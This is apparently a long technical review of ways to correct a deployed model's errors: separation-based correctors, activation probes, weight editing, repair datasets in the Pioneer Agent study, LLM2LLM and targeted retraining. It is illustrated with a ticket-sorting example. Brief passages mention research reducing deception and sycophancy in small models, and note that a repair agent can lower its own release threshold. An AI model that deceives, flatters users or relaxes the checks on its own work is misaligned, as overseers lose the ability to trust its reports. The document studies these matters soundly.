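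Almost all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface. In n dimensions, a ball of radius r contains a fraction rⁿ of the volume of a ball of radius 1, so in 100 dimensions a ball of radius 0.95 contains 0.6% of it. A random error in the ball of radius 1 will therefore almost certainly lie close to the surface.

Two random directions are also nearly perpendicular. In 2,000 dimensions, the angle between them is between 84° and 96° more than 99.99% of the time.

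Now draw a line from the centre to the error and place a plane across it at distance r from the centre. The plane cuts off a cap with the error inside. Other points lie in directions almost perpendicular to the line, so they reach hardly any distance along it and stay on the other side. For M points including the error, the probability that this works is at least

1 − rⁿ − ½(M − 1)(1 − r²)^(n/2)

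The term rⁿ is the chance that the error lies too close to the centre. The last term is an upper bound on the chance that any other point falls into the cap.

The cap's share of the volume shrinks rapidly as the number of dimensions grows. With r at 0.7, the cap could contain up to 1.7% of the volume in 10 dimensions, or about 1,700 of 100,000 correct cases. In 100 dimensions, it contains at most about one part in 10¹⁵. Gorban and colleagues calculate that, for 2.7 million random points in a 100-dimensional ball, there is a probability above 99% that every point can be separated from all the others by a plane.

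But a cap that tiny will also miss new errors. If errors occur at random places in the ball, a new error is no more likely to fall into the cap than a correct case is. A corrector built from one isolated error mostly memorizes that input, and it helps with future tickets only if they closely resemble the original.

### Many errors and clustered errors

To isolate several errors with one plane, the procedure points the plane towards their average. If k errors near the surface are perpendicular to one another, each reaches only about 1/√k along that direction, so the plane has to move closer to the centre to include them, and the cap it cuts off grows.

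Tyukin and colleagues calculated a lower bound on the probability of success for 2,000 dimensions and 100,000 correct cases. The bound drops once there are more than nine errors. They call their estimates rough and point out that they considered only one kind of separating plane, so the method may be able to handle more than nine. For 50 errors at exact right angles to one another, the cap formula still gives less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that any of the correct cases falls inside.

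Clustering helps much more. With 100 perpendicular errors, the plane is 0.1 from the centre, and the cap could contain about two of the 100,000 correct cases. If each pair of errors instead has an inner product of 0.1, a slight similarity, the plane can stay 0.33 from the centre and the cap will almost certainly contain none. Gorban and Tyukin give a bound for positively correlated errors that doesn't get worse as the number of errors grows.

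They also describe an earlier test on a pedestrian-detection neural network with 2,000 features, in which false detections were picked at random without clustering. A single plane removed several errors without harming the detector, but performance got worse as the number of errors grew.

The bounds for the ball hold if all the points are independent and spread evenly, and errors and correct cases come from the same distribution. Similar results hold for ellipsoids and bell-shaped distributions. Tyukin and colleagues also prove a version for independent features that range from 0 to 1. For ten errors and 99% certainty, its formula allows only two correct cases with 2,000 evenly distributed features, but trillions with 10,000.

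Gorban and colleagues later replaced the requirement that points be independent and identically distributed with the requirement that no extremely small region contain a large share of them. *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* (2021) adds theorems for data with fine-grained clusters. Still, hundreds of customers may write "I can't log in" in their support tickets, and if the right queue depends on information the sorter doesn't receive, its errors and correct cases have almost identical states, and no plane can separate them.

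### The pedestrian experiment

Tyukin and colleagues tested their correctors on the street videos from the section on sampling. The teacher was ResNet-18, a neural network with about 11 million parameters, trained on 600,000 images of pedestrians and 5.2 million other images. The student was a linear classifier with 2,016 parameters that used HOG features, which summarise the directions of edges in different parts of an image. It was trained on a subset of 55,000 pedestrian images and 130,000 others.

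To make the test more realistic, the researchers assumed they couldn't see inside either system. A separate program calculated 2,016 HOG features for each image patch. When the student and teacher disagreed on a patch, its features went into the error set. An operator could use the same approach for a student hosted by another company, by calculating features from the inputs.

The shorter video showed 4,039 full-figure pedestrians, and the longer one, with 1,208 frames, showed 8,435. Tyukin and colleagues first built correctors for false detections, using five clusters on the shorter video, and then added correctors for missed pedestrians. They plotted correct detections against false ones as they varied the student's threshold. On both videos, the curves with correctors were markedly better than the original student's. Tyukin and colleagues don't describe holding out any frames for testing,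 so some of the improvement may come from fixing the same errors that were used to build the correctors.

False detections rose noticeably at the beginning of both curves after the correctors for missed pedestrians were added. Manual inspection showed that all of these detections came from the teacher's mistakes. Some patches contained no pedestrian, some showed a person at the wrong size, and others showed objects that looked like people. Nobody had checked which model was right when the teacher and student disagreed, so the correctors had learned to repeat the teacher's errors.

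### Accepting or rejecting with a guarantee

The separation theorems assume that the data has many dimensions and a distribution without sharp peaks. *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024) presents a corrector whose guarantees require neither assumption. This corrector can accept or reject the student's answer but cannot supply a new one.

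The corrector has a separate rule for each possible answer. For tickets that the sorter sends to billing, the operator chooses a score that tends to be lower for errors, such as a Fisher discriminant. People label a sample, and the operator sets a threshold so that a chosen share Δ of the known errors falls at or below it. The corrector rejects every new billing ticket that scores at or below the threshold.

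The labelled errors are only a sample, so the corrector may reject a smaller share of future errors than Δ. An inequality from statistics limits how far a sample's distribution is likely to be from the true one, whatever the true one looks like. With M₋ labelled errors, the probability of rejecting a new error is at least the largest value, over all ε between 0 and 1, of

(Δ − ε) × (1 − 2·exp(−2·M₋·ε²))

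A similar bound covers correct answers. If the rule rejects a share a of M₊ labelled correct answers, the probability of accepting a new one is at least

1 − [a + ε + 2·exp(−2·M₊·ε²)]

for whichever ε gives the best result. If the rule rejects 20% of 1,000 correct answers, for example, it will accept at least 74% of future ones.

Tyukin and colleagues tested the method on photographs of broken Roman pottery, which a neural network had to sort into five types of vessel. For the first type, they had 288 labelled errors and set Δ to 0.9167. The best ε is about 0.095, which gives

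(0.9167 − 0.095) × (1 − 0.011) = 0.813

The corrector should therefore reject at least 81% of errors of this kind. The bound approaches Δ slowly as the number of labelled errors grows. With Δ at 0.9, it is 73% for 100 labelled errors, 84% for 1,000 and 88% for 10,000.

On its own, the network classified about 42% of the 887 test photographs correctly. The corrector accepted 157 of the network's answers, and 108 of those (69%) were right. It rejected about 90% of the errors but also about 71% of the correct answers. If people had to classify every rejected photograph, they would still classify 82% of the test set.

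For two of the five types, the corrector accepted more errors than the bound allowed. For one of them, it accepted 11 of 15 errors, or 73%, although the bound was 46%. Tyukin and colleagues attribute this to the small number of errors, but if the true rate were 46%, a result at least this bad would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. Another possible cause is that they used the same labelled photographs to choose the scores and to set the thresholds, although they acknowledge that the theorem requires separate data for these steps.

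The experiment also shows that a long list of features can have a much simpler underlying structure. The network produced 512 features for each photograph, but 14 combinations of them accounted for 99.87% of the variation. An operator who wants to rely on the separation theorems should first check how many combinations account for nearly all the variation.

### Error probes in language models

A language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, can also show when it is likely to be wrong. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained small classifiers, called probes, on the activations of Gemma 2 2B just before it wrote the answer to a three-digit addition. The probes predicted whether the first digit would be right with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Without further training, they were about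 85% accurate on the addition steps of word problems.

Sun and colleagues then used a probe to correct the model. Whenever the probe flagged a step, they added a remark such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model calculate the step again. Among 685 steps, the probe flagged 178 real errors and 22 correct answers. Across the versions of the remark they tried, recalculating fixed at most 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%), and most versions left all 22 correct answers intact. About half of the 685 steps were errors, so a larger share of the probe's flags would be false on a student that rarely makes mistakes.

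A larger set of tests also showed that detecting an error doesn't enable the model to fix it. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe on 100 mathematics problems to predict from a model's activations whether its reasoning would end in a wrong answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe scored 0.95 on 200 other problems (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Scores varied for other models and samples, and a separate analysis of 89 Qwen2.5-3B solutions gave 0.80.

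They tried to use this signal in four ways:

- Pushing the activations away from the probe's "error" direction changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points.
- The probe was a poor guide for choosing among several attempts. With 12 attempts per problem, its choice was right 62% of the time, compared with 75% for the most common answer. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems.
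- Having the model retry every problem lowered accuracy by 3 points. Even a perfect detector that triggered retries only after real errors would have added just 1 point.
- Copying activations from a correct solution into a new attempt reduced accuracy from 65% to 35%, and blending the two equally reduced it to zero.

Yuan and colleagues compare the probe to a thermometer, which measures a fever but can't cure it. They did not test whether training on the probe's signal would help.

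Operators should also compare a probe with simpler signals. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a score of 0.842 for predicting whether a program would be correct before the model had written any of it, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. But in *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which tested six models that write code by a different method, diffusion, probes had no consistent advantage over confidence scores. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that the model's internal states did not outperform every text-only method at predicting correctness across questions.

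### Passing flagged inputs to the teacher

If the student can't fix a flagged answer by itself, something else has to supply the missing knowledge. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) does this by regenerating flagged claims with the correct reference value in the prompt. Let e be the error rate before correction, d the share of errors that the detector flags and p the share of flagged errors that the second attempt repairs. If the second attempt spoils hardly any correct answers,

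new error rate = e × (1 − d·p)

For claims about molecular formulas, e was 22%, d was 82% and p was 97%, which gives a new error rate of 4.5%. If the second attempt had repaired 11.8% of flagged errors, as in the addition experiment, the rate would have fallen only to 19.9%.

When no reference value exists, the operator can pass the flagged input to the teacher, which then answers difficult cases instead of only checking the student's answers. If a probe can predict errors before the student answers, the operator can send the input straight to the teacher.

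Suppose the ticket sorter has a corrector that flags 60% of the sorter's errors and 4% of its correct outputs. The table shows how many of 10,000 tickets end up in the wrong queue under different arrangements. The counts hold if the teacher does as well on flagged tickets as it did in the audit and if its own answer is right whenever it catches an error.

| | Student wrong on 10% | Student wrong on 2% |
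|---|---|---|
| No corrector | 1,000 | 200 |
| Corrector changes the queue itself | 760 | 472 |
| Corrector passes the ticket to the teacher | 501 | 110 |
| Teacher sorts every ticket | 420 | 324 |

The second row is based on the generous assumption that the corrector always picks the right queue when it changes a wrong answer. Even so, the corrector more than doubles the better student's errors, because it changes 392 correct answers and only 120 wrong ones. A corrector should change answers by itself only if most of the answers it changes are wrong.

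Passing tickets to the teacher works much better. For the student that errs on 10%, it halves the errors while the teacher handles only 960 tickets. For the better student, it leaves about a third as many errors as the teacher would make sorting every ticket, because the teacher doesn't re-sort most of the tickets the student got right and so can't introduce errors there. In practice, the gain will probably be smaller, since tickets that are hard for the student are often harder for the teacher too.

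### Looking up stored corrections

An operator can store a model's errors and look up similar ones when a new input arrives. *Harnessing Large Language Models as Post-hoc Correctors* (Zhong, Zhou and Mottin, 2024) describes such a system for models that predict the properties of molecules. Its database contains examples with the model's prediction and the true answer. For each new molecule, the system retrieves the most similar examples and prompts a language model to decide whether to change the prediction. If the language model proposes a large change, the system gives it the original model's accuracy so far and prompts it to check again.

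This improved the predictions by up to 39%. But it requires a language model call for every input, so an operator with a small, fast student would want to use it only on inputs flagged by a corrector that uses less compute.

Stored corrections are easy to add and delete, but the system has to recognise when one applies. *MEMOIR* (2025) compares several methods after 15,000 corrections to a Llama 3 model. GRACE, which looks up stored corrections, gave the corrected answer 99% of the time for questions in their original wording, but only 28% of the time for rephrased ones. It did not change unrelated answers. The study's own method scored 87% on the original wording and 78% on rephrasings, with almost no effect on unrelated answers.

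For the ticket sorter, the score on rephrasings matters more, because customers rarely use the same words twice. A loose match can also apply an old correction to a ticket that belongs elsewhere. When the company moves refunds to a new team, someone has to find and delete the stored corrections that still send refund tickets to billing.

### Editing the weights

Weight editing avoids ordinary retraining but still changes the student. Methods such as MEMIT use a formula to calculate a change to selected weights that makes a model give a new answer to a particular question. A few edits may work well, but damage to the model can build up as more are made.

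In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in rounds of 100. The edits and the model's general abilities held up at first, but deteriorated rapidly after about 1,000 edits and had almost completely collapsed by 2,000.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues split each weight matrix into input-output mappings and ranked these by strength. The strongest mappings, which made up 5% of the total strength, were enough to recover about 63% of the model's original performance. They were also the most sensitive to disturbance, and repeated edits gradually turned them away from their original directions. The researchers therefore remove any part of an edit that would affect these mappings. With this protection, MEMIT still scored 83% on edited facts after 10,000 edits.

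Newer editors last much longer. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, made 20,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with several methods and measured how often it answered correctly:

| Method | Edited questions | Rephrased questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 37% | 36% | 39% |
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| AlphaEdit | 86% | 81% | 26% |
| UltraEdit | 90% | 87% | 50% |
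| StableEdit | 91% | 88% | 48% |

UltraEdit and StableEdit keep a running average and spread of the signals behind all previous edits and use these to rescale each new edit. This keeps the changes small and stops them from interfering with one another. After 500,000 edits on another dataset, a model edited with StableEdit still gave the new answer 72% of the time, and 67% of the time when the questions were rephrased. On five tests of general language ability, the model stayed close to its original level through 30,000 edits.

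Results depend heavily on the set-up. AlphaEdit scored 86% in this test but 0% on a Mistral model, and *MEMOIR* reports that it scored 2% after 7,000 edits to a Llama 3 model on the same dataset. Some abilities may also decline much earlier than others. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) measured how well edited models followed instructions. With the paper's own editing method, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 67% after 20 edits to 59% after 40.

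All these tests concern facts. An operator could try to edit a fact such as "this product name refers to a payment plan" into a ticket sorter. But a rule such as "a late refund takes priority over a crashing app" has to work for countless combinations of problems, so success at editing facts is weak evidence that editing would work for such rules.

### When to use a corrector instead of retraining

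A corrector is the obvious choice when the operator can't change the student's weights or needs a fix the same day. It also suits errors that are few and similar, such as the tickets about the misunderstood payment plan. The operator can build a discriminant from a handful of examples, test it on fresh tickets and delete it if it causes trouble. A corrector is more useful when a teacher or a person can take the flagged cases.

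Retraining makes more sense when errors are scattered. Each error would need its own plane, which would rarely catch any new errors, while a plane broad enough to cover many of them would also catch correct cases. Retraining is also worth considering if a corrector has to reject most of the student's work, as in the pottery test. Correctors that read a student's internal states depend on that version of the student. If the company replaces the sorter, the operator will have to rebuild these correctors because the new sorter will compute different internal states.

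An operator can also start with correctors and retrain later. Once many correctors have accumulated, the operator can use the corrected student to teach a copy without correctors, as Gorban and colleagues suggest. *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (2020) describes the same step using randomly generated examples, which the corrected student labels and the copy trains on. The copy can then learn the corrections in its own weights. It will also learn the errors of any correctors that fire when they shouldn't, so the operator should remove faulty correctors first.

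## Retraining the student on its errors

The simplest way to retrain the ticket sorter is to train it on only the 850 tickets it misrouted, labeled with the right queues. The student will probably learn to sort these tickets correctly, but the training can overwrite old skills because nothing in the data rewards the student for keeping its other answers. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The student can also learn too broad a rule. If 40 corrected tickets all mention the same payment plan and all belong in billing, the student may start sending every ticket that mentions the plan to billing, even one that reports a crash on the plan's web page.

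A repair dataset therefore has to contain more than corrected errors. *Pioneer Agent*, which Fastino Labs published in April 2026, describes how to build one. In its system, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 starts from a log that gives a verdict, a correct answer and a reason for each of the student's outputs. The agent then diagnoses the errors, writes training data, retrains the student and decides whether to release the result. A team could follow the same steps by hand.

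### Grouping errors by cause

In one of the agent's test cases, which resembles the ticket sorter, a small model sorted 2,999 requests to a digital assistant into 30 categories and got 453 wrong. The agent counted which categories the model confused, then looked for the cause of each confusion.

The model had sent 39 of the 40 failed requests about flight status to the general "time" category, along with 23 of the 26 failed requests about the wait for a replacement card. Both kinds of request begin with "how long". It also confused requests to change the assistant's language with requests for a translation, with 25 failures in each direction. The largest group of failures was 58 requests to change a user name. The model had sent 39 of these to a catch-all category, which suggested that it had been trained on too few examples.

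The cause of the errors determines what data to write. Fixing the "how long" errors requires requests from several categories that begin with those words, while fixing the user name errors mostly requires more examples. For the ticket sorter, a table of the chosen queue against the right queue gives a first grouping, but someone still has to read the tickets to find the cause. Billing tickets that went to the technical faults queue might share a misunderstood product name, or they might date from before a change in the routing guide.

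### Errors that training cannot fix

The agent labels each group as fixable or external. External causes include badly written prompts, mismatched answer formats and ambiguous inputs. In one run, accuracy fell to 11% because the evaluation left out the required system prompt, so more training data would have been the wrong remedy.

Some errors come from the limits of a small model. When the agent trained a 3-billion-parameter model on trivia questions, it attributed 89% of the failures to facts the model didn't know. Training stopped at 48.6% accuracy. An operator could train such a model on the answers to the logged questions, but that would do little for questions nobody has asked yet.

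Corrupted inputs need more care because some help training and others harm it. A typo leaves the right answer unchanged, so the agent keeps such cases and pairs them with clean versions. It excludes cases where the corruption changes the meaning. In one maths problem, "bought" had become "didn't buy", but the recorded answer still assumed the purchase. Training on that case would teach the student to ignore "didn't".

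For the ticket sorter, the company would set aside the "I can't log in" tickets that nobody can sort without the payment record, and any tickets for which the routing guide gives no answer.

### Probing the student

A group of logged errors may be a coincidence, so before writing training data, the agent tests each fixable group by writing new inputs that should trigger the same mistake and running the student on them. If the student confuses two categories, the new inputs are borderline cases between them. If it fails on long inputs, the agent lengthens short inputs that the student handled correctly until the student fails.

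Suppose the company writes 20 new tickets about the misunderstood payment plan. At its usual error rate of 10%, the sorter would misroute about two of them, and six or more by chance only about 1% of the time. Six failures are therefore good evidence of a real weakness. If the sorter gets only one or two wrong, the logged errors probably had some other cause.

Passing the probes is weaker evidence than failing them, because tickets written by a model tend to be tidier than customers' tickets. The agent adds failed probes to the training data, which saves work, but those probes can then no longer be used to test whether the repair succeeded.

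### What goes into the repair set

The agent builds the dataset from three parts:

| Part | Share | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected errors | 40–60% | Teach the right answer |
| Near-miss counterexamples | 25–35% | Show where the new answer stops applying |
| Replayed old training data | 10–20% | Preserve existing skills |

The company might first hold back 170 of its 850 corrected tickets for testing, keeping near-identical tickets on the same side of the split. If the remaining 680 make up half of the repair set, the company could fill the other half with 408 counterexamples and 272 old tickets, for a total of 1,360.

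A near-miss counterexample looks like a corrected error but has a different answer. For the payment plan, it could be a ticket that mentions the plan's name but reports a crash, so it belongs in technical faults. The agent writes one counterexample for each difficult case. It uses more counterexamples when the student chooses a category too often, and more corrected errors when the student misses a category. The teacher's 270 false alarms may include some natural counterexamples, but any used for training can't also be used to test for regressions.

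Before replaying old training data, the operator should also search it for each cause of the student's errors and correct the labels. If the old data labelled the payment plan as software, for example, replaying those tickets would teach the student the same error again.

The right amount of replay also depends on where training starts. The agent always restarts from the original base model, so that the new dataset fully determines the behaviour and the operator can undo a bad repair by returning to the previous dataset. But a student that restarts from the base model and sees only a tenth or a fifth of its old data could lose much of what it learned from the rest. Neither of the two deployment studies in *Pioneer Agent* tests this, because both began with models not previously trained for the task. In the simulated deployments, the agent trained on all its accumulated data. An operator who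 restarts from the base model should do the same, and use small replay samples only when training continues from the current student.

The agent also limits repetition by requiring at least three to five differently worded patterns in each category, and it matches the examples' lengths to those of real inputs. No category may have more than three times as many examples as another. This balancing stops the student from over-predicting the most common category, but the student may then predict rare categories too often in live traffic, where the categories aren't balanced.

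When the student writes text, a good correction changes as little as possible. If the teacher rewrites the whole answer, the student also has to learn the teacher's style. In one experiment, a programming model trained on its own correct solutions reached 96.9% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 94.5% when solutions from GPT-4.1 were added to the training data, a difference of only four problems out of 164.

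An agent that works in steps also needs examples of recovering from mistakes, which flawless runs don't contain. In the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report*, annotators supply the right action for each key error and explain the correction. When the student keeps scoring badly, the teacher takes over from the state the student has reached and finishes the task, producing a record of how to recover.

### The release rule

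By default, the agent releases a new model only if the model scores at least 0.96 on the logged failures and causes at most two regressions in a sample of cases the old model got right. It must also stay within the regression limit on the previous round's evaluation set, so that a new repair doesn't undo the last one.

If a model fails, the agent's next step depends on the score:

- Below 0.80, it rebuilds the data.
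- Between 0.80 and 0.95, it keeps the data and changes the training settings.
- Above 0.95, it adds two or three examples for each remaining pattern of error.
- If the score is lower than in the previous attempt, it returns to the earlier data and settings.

The limit of two regressions is stricter when the sample is larger. *Pioneer Agent* sets the sample at 30% to 100% of the number of failures, which for 850 misrouted tickets means 255 to 850 test cases. A repair that spoils 1% of the sorter's 9,000 correct answers, or about 90, would still stay within the limit about half the time with 255 test cases, but less than 1% of the time with 850.

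The agent may also lower the 0.96 threshold after deciding that training can't fix the remaining errors. That is sometimes sensible, but it lets the system that made the repair relax the standard for judging it. A person should approve any such change.

### Results from Pioneer Agent

In the request-sorting test, the agent trained the model on 1,254 examples. *Pioneer Agent* reports an improvement from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the first figure is the original model's accuracy on all 2,999 requests, while the second is the repaired model's accuracy on only the 453 requests that the original got wrong. The repaired model got 450 of those right.

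Using the same requests for both figures would make little difference. The repaired model also kept 197 of 198 correct answers in the regression sample, which implies an accuracy of about 99.5% on the full log. The more serious problem is that the evaluation used all the failures after corrected versions of them had gone into the training data. A model that had only memorised the corrections could have scored just as well. The result shows that the model learned its corrections and lost few correct answers in the regression sample, but it doesn't show how many new errors the model would avoid. The loss is also uncertain, because one regression in 198 is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.8%, or about 70 of the 2,546 requests the model originally got right.

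The agent then added 17 examples aimed at two of the three remaining errors. Accuracy on the failures dropped to 98.5%, which meant about four more errors, so the agent went back to the earlier model. The whole run took about an hour and cost an estimated $3.48.

In a second test, which involved finding names of people, places and organisations in news text, the score rose from 0.345 to 0.810 out of 1, and about 30% of the failures remained. But the agent also replaced the student with a larger model and raised the confidence needed to report a name from the usual 0.5 to 0.99, so the result doesn't show how much the repair data contributed.

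The other seven scenarios use synthetic logs. Fastino Labs took public test questions, added typos, false premises and other noise, and fed the altered questions to the agent in three stages. The share of harmful examples rose from 15% in the first stage to 25% in the second and 40% in the third. These scenarios do hold back 30% of each stage's data for testing.

For comparison, Fastino Labs retrained models on the entire unfiltered log. About 30% of the noisy failures received no correction, so the model trained on its own wrong answers. About half of the harmful examples received a wrong correction. The table shows the five scenarios that measure accuracy.

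| Task | Agent, clean data | Agent, final | Unfiltered, clean data | Unfiltered, final | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (Llama) | 73.5% | 76.1% | 34.0% | 33.1% | 43.0 points |
| Science questions (Llama) | 74.2% | 78.4% | 52.9% | 55.8% | 22.6 points |
| Maths (Llama) | 27.8% | 34.8% | 19.8% | 14.5% | 20.3 points |
| Programming (Qwen) | 89.0% | 90.3% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 17.8 points |
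| Maths (Qwen) | 75.9% | 81.2% | 71.6% | 64.7% | 16.5 points |

Unfiltered retraining lowered accuracy on trivia by only 0.9 points and raised it slightly on the science questions. The abstract wrongly states that "naive retraining degrades by up to 43 points", but 43 points is the final gap between the two methods on trivia. That gap was already 39.5 points when both methods had used only clean data, so bad log entries can't explain most of it.

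The harm from unfiltered retraining is clearest in the Qwen maths scenario, where it cut accuracy from 71.6% to 62.6% after the first noisy stage, while the agent's model improved to 77.6%. The agent keeps the old model whenever a new attempt scores lower, so its released model can't get worse in these scenarios. Adding the same safeguard to the unfiltered method would have prevented the drop.

A controlled experiment isolated the effect of choosing examples by giving every example a correct label. On a test set of 572 maths problems, the model scored 56.6% before retraining, 64.4% after retraining on unfiltered data, 71.2% on clean data alone and 72.2% on the agent's selection. Even unfiltered retraining helped when the labels were correct. The agent's one-point lead over clean data is well within the margin of error, and its selection did slightly worse on the noisy problems (61.7% against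 62.6%). Filtering out harmful examples seems worthwhile, but the experiment gives little evidence that the agent's elaborate mix is better than a clean dataset.

### Repairs by AI researchers

AI agents can also develop the repair methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues describe agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic and reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

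The failures were measurable, which matters because an agent with a reliable score can try an idea and see whether the score improves. It doesn't need to judge beforehand which ideas are good. Models were poor at that kind of judgement in the TASTE test of research proposals, where they had to predict which ideas experts would prefer. For the ticket sorter, the score would have to come from adjudicated tickets, not from agreement with the teacher.

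### Writing new problems from old mistakes

Most operators have too few corrected errors to retrain a student and need a way to produce more. In *LLM2LLM*, Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues (2024) had a teacher write new problems based on the ones a student failed. The student was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and the main teacher was GPT-3.5. Both are long outdated, but the experiments isolate the effects of several choices that still matter.

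Lee and colleagues trained the student on a small seed set of problems with known answers, then tested it on the same problems. For each problem the student still got wrong, the teacher saw the problem and its answer and wrote a new problem that tested the same idea. The researchers added the new problems to the training data, restarted from the original model and repeated the cycle ten times.

This differs from an audit because the student's errors were found by checking against known labels, so the teacher never had to decide whether the student was right. The teacher could even be weak at the task, as long as it could write a sound variation of a solved problem.

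The results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, were:

| Seed problems | Problems added by the teacher | Accuracy with seeds only | Accuracy with added problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 391 | 1.0% | 19.6% |
| 747 | 2,573 | 21.3% | 30.9% |
| 7,473 (all) | 14,925 | 36.0% | 41.2% |

The gain is largest when real data is scarce. With 74 seed problems, the added problems helped almost as much as collecting ten times as many real ones, which gave 21.3% accuracy. Nearly 15,000 new problems raised accuracy by only about five points when added to the full set.

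Much of the gain came from having more data of any kind. In a comparison with 100 seed problems, training on the seeds alone gave 1.6% accuracy. Adding problems reworded without regard to the student's errors gave 18.1%, adding new problems based on those errors gave 23.7%, and adding the same number of real problems gave 19.9%. But on TREC, where the task is to sort questions by type and is closer to sorting tickets, real data gave 89.2% and generated data gave 78.8%.

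Repeating the cycle also mattered. When the teacher wrote roughly the same number of problems in a single round, the student's accuracy was 16.3%. With ten rounds, each new batch could target what the student still got wrong.

### Why copies of copies made the student worse

Lee and colleagues let the teacher base new problems only on seed problems. When they also let it use its own earlier problems, the student's accuracy fell from 23.75% to 18.32%, although it trained on about nine times as many added problems.

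Their explanation is that some of the teacher's problems contained logical errors, and new problems based on these inherited them. The data also drifted away from the original problems. The growth of the dataset shows why this can happen so fast. If n is the number of seeds, p the share of problems the student gets wrong in each round and j the number of rounds, the final size is

building on seeds only: n × (1 + j·p)

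building on everything: n × (1 + p)^j

With 100 seeds, ten rounds and p at 46%, the formulas give 560 and about 4,400 problems, close to the 571 and 4,402 in the real datasets. The original problems made up 18% of the first dataset and 2% of the second.

Suppose 5% of the teacher's new problems contained a fresh mistake, and every problem based on a flawed one was flawed too. About 4% of the first dataset would then be wrong, compared with 15% of the second. The true difference could be larger, because a student is more likely to "fail" a problem whose recorded answer is wrong, so the procedure would pick flawed problems for copying more often than sound ones.

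On CaseHOLD, a legal dataset, the same change lowered accuracy by less than one point, so the damage varies by task. The safe policy is still to base every new example on an adjudicated ticket and to record which ticket it came from. If a ticket's label later turns out to be wrong, the operator can delete every example derived from that ticket.

Lee and colleagues also found that restarting from the original model worked better than continuing to train the latest version, scoring 23.75% against 14.71%. They suspect that continued training overfits the few seed problems. The comparison isn't clean, because continued training used only 230 added problems, while restarting used 471.

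### Retraining a small part of the network

Instead of adding old data to protect the student's skills, an operator can restrict which weights the repair may change. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, look for the parts of a language model that contribute to a set of errors and retrain only those. They search the model's MLP blocks, which hold a large share of its weights. Each row of weights in these blocks computes one number, and the method works as follows:

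1. Collect problems that the model got right and problems that it got wrong. For the wrong ones, a stronger model edits only the faulty steps.
2. Freeze the weights and search for rows that make the corrected answers more likely when they are switched off. The search also penalises any loss on the problems the model already solved.
3. Let the model, with these rows off, write four answers to each failed problem, and adjust the selection towards rows whose removal leads to correct answers.
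4. Switch rows back on wherever this doesn't reduce accuracy.
5. Switch on the rest as well, and train only those rows on the corrected answers.

For a mixed set of maths errors, this selected 1.4% to 1.5% of the rows. On Qwen3-8B, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 80% to 91%. LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, reached 88%. The difference was much larger on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Test | Original model | After LoRA | After RESCUE |
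|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73% | 50% | 77% |
| MATH-500, which has harder problems | 48% | 29% | 47% |
| Average of eight other benchmarks | 62.4% | 56.6% | 61.2% |

RESCUE's side effects here are small, about one point on the other benchmarks. But the LoRA run lowered accuracy on the very task it was meant to repair by 23 points, which suggests that its settings were unsuitable, so the comparison probably overstates RESCUE's advantage.

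The method did less well on medical questions. After the repair, Llama correctly answered 81% of the questions it had previously failed, but its accuracy on the wider medical benchmark stayed at 59%. Its average on the eight other benchmarks fell from 62.4% to 59.75%. The 81% covers the whole repair set, about three quarters of which was training data. If Llama had learned all of its training questions, it could have reached 81% by answering only 24% of the held-out questions correctly. Qwen's medical accuracy rose by one point, the same as with LoRA.

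Liu and colleagues also checked whether the selected rows caused a type of mistake or only responded to a certain wording. They reworded the maths problems, switched off the same rows and measured accuracy without retraining. Switching off the rows had raised Qwen's accuracy by 74 to 91 points on the original wording, depending on the type of problem, but raised it by only 8 to 23 points on the new wording. Llama's gains shrank less, from 56 to 94 points down to 18 to 66. Part of the mechanism therefore carries over to new wording, but many errors come back.

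Earlier repairs held up fairly well when Liu and colleagues repaired five types of maths error one after another, and none lost more than 8 points. This could be useful to an operator who finds new errors every month, though all five sets contained school maths problems and each set varied a single pattern.

### Patching single errors or whole groups

All these methods begin with errors that somebody has already observed. In *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue against starting there. The errors that remain after each repair are rarer and take longer to appear, so an operator who waits for each one will spend most of the time on the last few.

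Chang and colleagues give the example of a driving system that was involved in a fatal crash with a parked fire engine in 2023 and failed near a parked school bus in 2025. They think the developer fixed the first problem but not the general one of how to behave around stopped public service vehicles with people nearby. They infer the first fix from the lack of later reports, so the example illustrates their argument but doesn't prove it.

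The argument also has a mathematical form. A model fails in M scenarios, and in each round it meets one scenario at random. If it still fails there, the developer tries to fix that scenario and succeeds with probability p. When s scenarios remain, the chance of meeting and fixing one of them is p·s/M, so the next success takes M/(p·s) rounds on average. Adding up these waits from s = M down to s = 1 gives

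expected rounds, one scenario at a time = (M / p) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)

Now suppose the scenarios fall into K equal groups with a common cause, and a successful repair fixes a whole group. With success probability q, the same reasoning gives

expected rounds, one group at a time = (K / q) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K)

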